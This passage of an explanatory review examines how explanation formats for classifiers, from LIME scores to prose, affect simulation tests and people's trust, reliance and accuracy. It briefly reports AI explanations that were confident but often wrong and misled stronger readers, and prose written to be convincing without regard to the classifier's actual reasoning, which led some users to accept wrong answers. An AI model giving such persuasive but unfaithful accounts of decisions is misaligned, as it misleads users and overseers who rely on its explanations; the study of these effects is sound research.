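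In a further experiment, Hong and Roth gave the reader the passage and trained a small model to imitate each of the three classifiers, either on answers alone or on answers with explanations. Training on chains of thought improved the imitation of Llama 3 by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. The templates, including those that quoted whole sentences, changed imitation by at most 1 point. The quoted sentences no longer seemed to help once the passage was available, though learning from explanations is also a different task from reading one.

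### Readers that solve the task themselves

A reader who knows English can predict much of a review classifier's behaviour without any explanation. For example, an English speaker going only by meaning would correctly predict the example classifier's output for four of these six sentences: "The film is great", "The film is bad", "The film is dull", and the same three with "not". The reader would be wrong about "not great" and "not dull" because the classifier gets those wrong. This reader would score high on a test made up mostly of the other four, leaving little for an explanation to improve.

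Poché and colleagues found that language models behave much like this reader. Four models with 8 to about 15 billion parameters received 20 texts with a classifier's predictions, then predicted which class it would assign to each of 20 more. Each model did this with and without explanations, which were LIME scores, prose or concepts (groups of related words representing the classifier's internal features). The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a reader who always gave the true class would score 50%.

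On long film reviews, all four models gave the true class more than 90% of the time, even without examples or explanations, but matched the classifier in only 45% to 53% of cases. Across all six datasets, concepts typically raised the scores of three models by one to three points. LIME scores reliably helped only one model, and prose helped none. The fourth model, the weakest, did worse with most explanations. Explicitly telling the models to imitate the classifier, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

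In Poché and colleagues' study, the gains from explanations were clearest for groups of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the true class is hard to guess.

Hiding the class names is one remedy, but it can reward explanations that merely reveal those names. If "positive" and "negative" become "Class_1" and "Class_2", the reader has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a biography that the classifier had labelled "surgeon". This was no better than no explanation when the class names were visible. When they were hidden, it beat the best real method by 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8 points, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked.

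The first of these findings weakens Hong and Roth's ranking. GPT-5-mini wasn't given the passage for the question-answering task, but an explanation could reveal enough of it for the model to try answering the question itself. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how much of the passage each format reveals, which fits the low scores for single words and shortened rewrites.

This can't be the full explanation, since randomly chosen sentences gained only 4.5 points for Llama 3, compared with 16.9 for the influential ones. That difference could also have another explanation, because many of the unanswerable questions in this dataset closely imitate answerable ones, so the second question may often concern the same sentence as the first. The lead of 0.4 to 5 points for the model's own reasoning is the part of the result that most clearly concerns the individual model.

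The size of the gain also varies between sets of tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Karvonen and colleagues tested ordinary explanations from two models on five readers, ranging from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, and found no gain for either model's explanations. After training, the models' explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because they used different tasks.

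### Formats that change the classifier

Simulation tests treat the classifier as fixed, but a language model may classify differently when it also has to give an explanation. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues measured this with four models that sorted pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Each model was given one or five labelled pictures per class, with two to four classes, and then classified a new picture. It gave either the class alone or the class with an explanation in one of four formats.

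The last column of the table shows a separate language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how far the explanation named features that set the chosen class apart from the others.

| Requested explanation | Accuracy, all four models | Accuracy, Qwen3 VL 8B | Accuracy, other three | Distinguishing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% | |
| Prose | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 3.69 |
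| List of features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 3.62 |
| IF–THEN rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 3.91 |
| Logical axioms | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% | 3.10 |

Average accuracy fell with each step towards a more formal explanation, but Qwen3 VL 8B accounts for most of the drop. The other three models lost only 0.8 points between no explanation and axioms, which is less than the uncertainty in each model's figure. Llama 4 Scout was slightly more accurate with axioms than with no explanation. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take the overall drop as evidence that deciding and explaining together is harder than deciding alone, but it is safer to conclude that a demanding format can disrupt some models.

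These figures describe the classifier's accuracy, and nobody tested whether readers could predict its decisions. The ratings in the last column are the closest available measure, since a reader who knows which features separate the classes can apply that knowledge to the next picture. IF–THEN rules received the highest ratings, and higher-rated explanations tended to accompany correct classifications.

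A simulation test of such a model must use the same request for an explanation every time it records an answer. Qwen3's accuracy differed by 12 points between the plain request and the request for axioms, so it must have classified at least 12% of the pictures differently. A reader who used its axioms to predict its answers to the plain request would in effect be predicting a different classifier from the one the axioms explain.

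## How the format affects people's trust and decisions

User studies often mix up four effects that an explanation can have: people may like it, feel that they understand the decision, rely on the classifier, or decide more accurately. Suppose a moderator on a film site sees the review "The film is not great" labelled "positive", with the explanation "The reviewer thinks highly of the film". The moderator may find the explanation clear, feel well informed and leave the label as it is. Researchers using a questionnaire would count this as a success even though the label is wrong.

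Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies. One of the earlier classifications they describe puts trust and reliance in a single category. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, distinguish trust, which is a willingness to rely on a system, from reliance, which is what people actually do. Sun defines "utility" as how much an explanation helps people achieve their goal, such as making a correct decision, and distinguishes it from plausibility.

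Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure what people do with two rates:

agreement = share of the AI's correct answers that people accept

recovery = share of the AI's wrong answers that people replace with the correct one

If the AI is right in a share c of cases, then

accuracy = c × agreement + (1 − c) × recovery.

Someone who accepts every answer the AI gives agrees with it 100% of the time, has a recovery of 0, and is exactly as accurate as the AI. Researchers call accepting its wrong answers over-reliance.

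### What people like

Naveed and colleagues had 166 people compare prose explanations with coloured words for six product reviews. The participants rated the two formats on six scales, from −2 (coloured words much better) to 2 (prose much better), and preferred the prose on all six.

| Scale | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
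| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Mental effort (positive if prose took less) | 0.83 |

Except for mental effort, which was clearly distinct, the scales measured nearly the same thing. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99. The "decision support" scale also measured opinion, since participants rated statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision" and nobody checked their decisions.

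The published prompts show that ChatGPT wrote the prose without access to the classifier behind the coloured words, a neural network trained to detect fake reviews. The first prompt contained the review and suggestions of what to look for, based on interviews with ten people about what makes a review seem fake. ChatGPT had to decide for itself whether the review was real or fake and give at least two or three reasons. The second prompt contained only ChatGPT's answer and an instruction to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

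The comparison therefore changed the format, the source of the explanation and the decision being explained at the same time. It shows that people prefer an argument about the review, written to convince them, to coloured words without reasons, but not that prose explains a classifier better. If ChatGPT classified "The film is not great" itself, it would probably call the review negative and give good reasons, but those reasons wouldn't explain why the example classifier calls it positive. ChatGPT had also classified all six product reviews correctly, so the study could not test whether its prose would make people accept a mistake.

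Some of the explanations gave doubtful reasons for judging a review genuine or fake. One treated a misspelling as a sign of a genuine customer, while another treated awkward grammar as a sign of a fake. A third criticised a review for not mentioning the Kindle's screen or battery, although the product was an e-book. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether the explanations were faithful to the model, and they recommend testing future explanations against both the model and the evidence.

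Clinicians also liked prose. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students used an AI system that suggested findings on chest X-rays. Prose had the best average rank of four displays (1.85), ahead of prose with a heat map (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and a heat map alone (3.11). The participants thought they were using four different systems, and on average they judged the one with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with prose, although both were equally accurate.

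People do not always prefer prose, however. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, students solving visual puzzles rated the AI's probabilities at 4.42 out of 5 for clarity and its prose at 3.50. Other students, answering questions about written arguments, rated the prose at 4.40 and the probabilities at 3.74.

### Feeling informed

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

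| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, while the explanation raised only confidence. These results combine prose and heat maps, so they don't show that prose in particular raised confidence. The 2020 study *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* found no evidence that explanations raised confidence beyond the effect of the AI's advice. The loan experiment by Forrest and colleagues is closer to a test of prose because it compared prose with a table. Prose readers felt they understood more than table readers did, but they were worse at picking out the facts in the applicant's favour.

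Sometimes text doesn't even make people feel informed. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained an Austrian system for estimating job-seekers' chances of finding work. Like the example classifier, it adds up points and converts the total into a probability. Thirty people saw the same flowchart. Ten also got written comments, ten heard a researcher explain it, and ten could click on parts of it to read more.

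The group with written comments had more, and more serious, difficulties understanding than the other two groups, and several members remarked on the amount of text. A car mechanic found it "hard for me to understand something like that just by reading it" and preferred to ask questions. But readers of the clickable version, which also consisted of text, were satisfied, so the problem may have been the amount of text shown at once or having nothing to do but read. The evidence comes from interviews with small groups. Schmude and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people disliked text but performed better with it.

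Length matters even for short explanations. The clinicians took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds with a prose one. Participants in Naveed and colleagues' study strongly preferred prose overall, but some found it wordy or repetitive.

### Accepting wrong answers

The clearest evidence that prose explanations make people over-rely on AI comes from a study in which clinicians each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays. The AI's suggestion was right for 70% of the images. Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. But when the AI was wrong, clinicians were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with prose than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together.

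Radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the suggested finding was right. An explanation can describe real features of an X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis. When the AI was wrong but its prose was comparatively correct, clinicians were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. Their greater willingness to accept prose helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, making them 6.6 points more accurate with prose than with a heat map. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons and did not adjust the significance levels in their main results for this, so the individual differences are less certain than they appear.

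Cohen and colleagues' second experiment gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They divided 100 students into five groups of 20, and each student solved ten visual puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten. Students who received this help as prose corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors (13 of only 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who saw its probabilities for all eight possible answers. A test across all four kinds of help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

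Even a significant difference between the groups would not have shown that the format caused it, because the conditions differed in other ways. The prose came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles separately for each condition to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so the two groups did not see the same set of mistakes. The probabilities may also have helped simply by showing which answer the network ranked second.

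Prose lowered overall accuracy only slightly, because students who saw it accepted more of the AI's correct answers (84.2%, compared with 75.8% for probabilities). By the formula above, their accuracy was 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 = 57.0%, which is 3.5 points below the 60.5% for probabilities. Without any AI, students solved 24.6% of the puzzles.

In a fact-checking task, Warren and colleagues found no sign that prose explanations increased over-reliance on the AI. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, generated with Sun and colleagues' CLUE method. A third read only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

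| Measure | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Rated helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People found both kinds of prose more helpful than the restatement, but the differences in how often they used the AI's verdicts were not significant. Participants most often named the evidence as a basis for their decisions. One wrote that the explanations sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

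This experiment measured reliance, not whether people could tell true claims from false ones. In a pilot, participants answered "true" or "false" by reading the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". The second option was always safe because participants didn't have to do the research, so they may have chosen it more readily than they would at work. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented over-reliance.

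### When prose improved decisions

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment used verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was ChatGPT-5, and the researchers again chose the questions so that it answered six of ten correctly. Each group had 20 students.

| Help in addition to the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
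| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanations by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanations by ChatGPT | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who read ChatGPT's prose accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were significantly more accurate than every other group, and the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Their advantage in correcting errors is less certain than their advantage in accuracy, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, which looks like a copying error. No group answered without the AI, so it's unclear how well the students would have done alone.

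Probabilities worked poorly here, possibly because ChatGPT often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. ChatGPT stated these numbers when asked, whereas DCNet calculated its probabilities from its output scores. Calculated probabilities can mislead too. The example classifier gives a higher probability to its wrong decision on "The film is not great" than to its correct decision on the review about the dull plot.

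The two kinds of prose also had different content. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on each of the four possible answers, so readers could compare the case for the AI's choice with its comments on the others. This difference may matter. In a pilot study described in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), when the classifier was wrong, explanations of its two most likely classes helped people more than an explanation of the top class alone. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their two experiments also differed in task and model, so they can't tell which difference was responsible.

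Among the clinicians, prose improved decisions only in combination with a heat map. When correct suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones came with poor explanations, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and 7.1 points over prose alone. When explanation quality did not match whether the suggestion was correct, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a difference just short of significance.

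### Is persuasive prose dangerous?

The argument against prose explanations is that they make people trust a system whether or not it deserves trust, so people accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. There is good evidence that prose increases trust. Naveed and colleagues' participants found prose explanations more trustworthy even though the explanations had no connection with the classifier, and the clinicians overestimated the system that used prose.

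The link between trust and acceptance is less clear. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.43 between how much people trusted the AI and how often they used its verdicts. They also report negative correlations within each of the three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive one because the groups used the verdicts about equally often.

Whether greater acceptance does harm depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose prose explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's correct answers and 20 points less likely to correct its wrong ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, people's accuracy falls by 5 points (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5). If it is right 95% of the time, their accuracy rises by 3.75 points. Even then, people miss more of the AI's errors, and in medicine a few missed errors may matter more than average accuracy.

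The main reply is that prose helps when readers can check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations rarely help people and an AI together outperform either alone, and that an explanation's value depends on whether it lets people verify the AI's answer. The LSAT experiment fits this argument best, because students could compare the question, the possible answers and the explanations, which were all text. The clinicians' results with prose and heat maps also fit, since a heat map shows where to look for what the prose describes. Warren and colleagues' findings are compatible with the reply but can't confirm it, because their study had no group without evidence.

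A prose explanation may not help people even when they can see the input. The students with the visual puzzles could see every panel, but Claude's prose did not significantly improve their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating a verbal description into shapes takes extra mental effort. People may also read prose instead of checking for themselves, since those in the fact-checking study opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation.

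On balance, the persuasion argument is strongest when a fluent explanation supports one answer and checking it takes skill, as with the clinicians' prose without a heat map. It is weakest when the prose compares several answers to a question about a text. Few studies support either conclusion, and the LSAT result comes from 80 students.

Checking a text explanation against the input also can't show why the classifier made a mistake, however well the explanation is designed. A moderator who reads "The film is not great" can see that the label is wrong, but has to run the classifier on an altered review to find out why.
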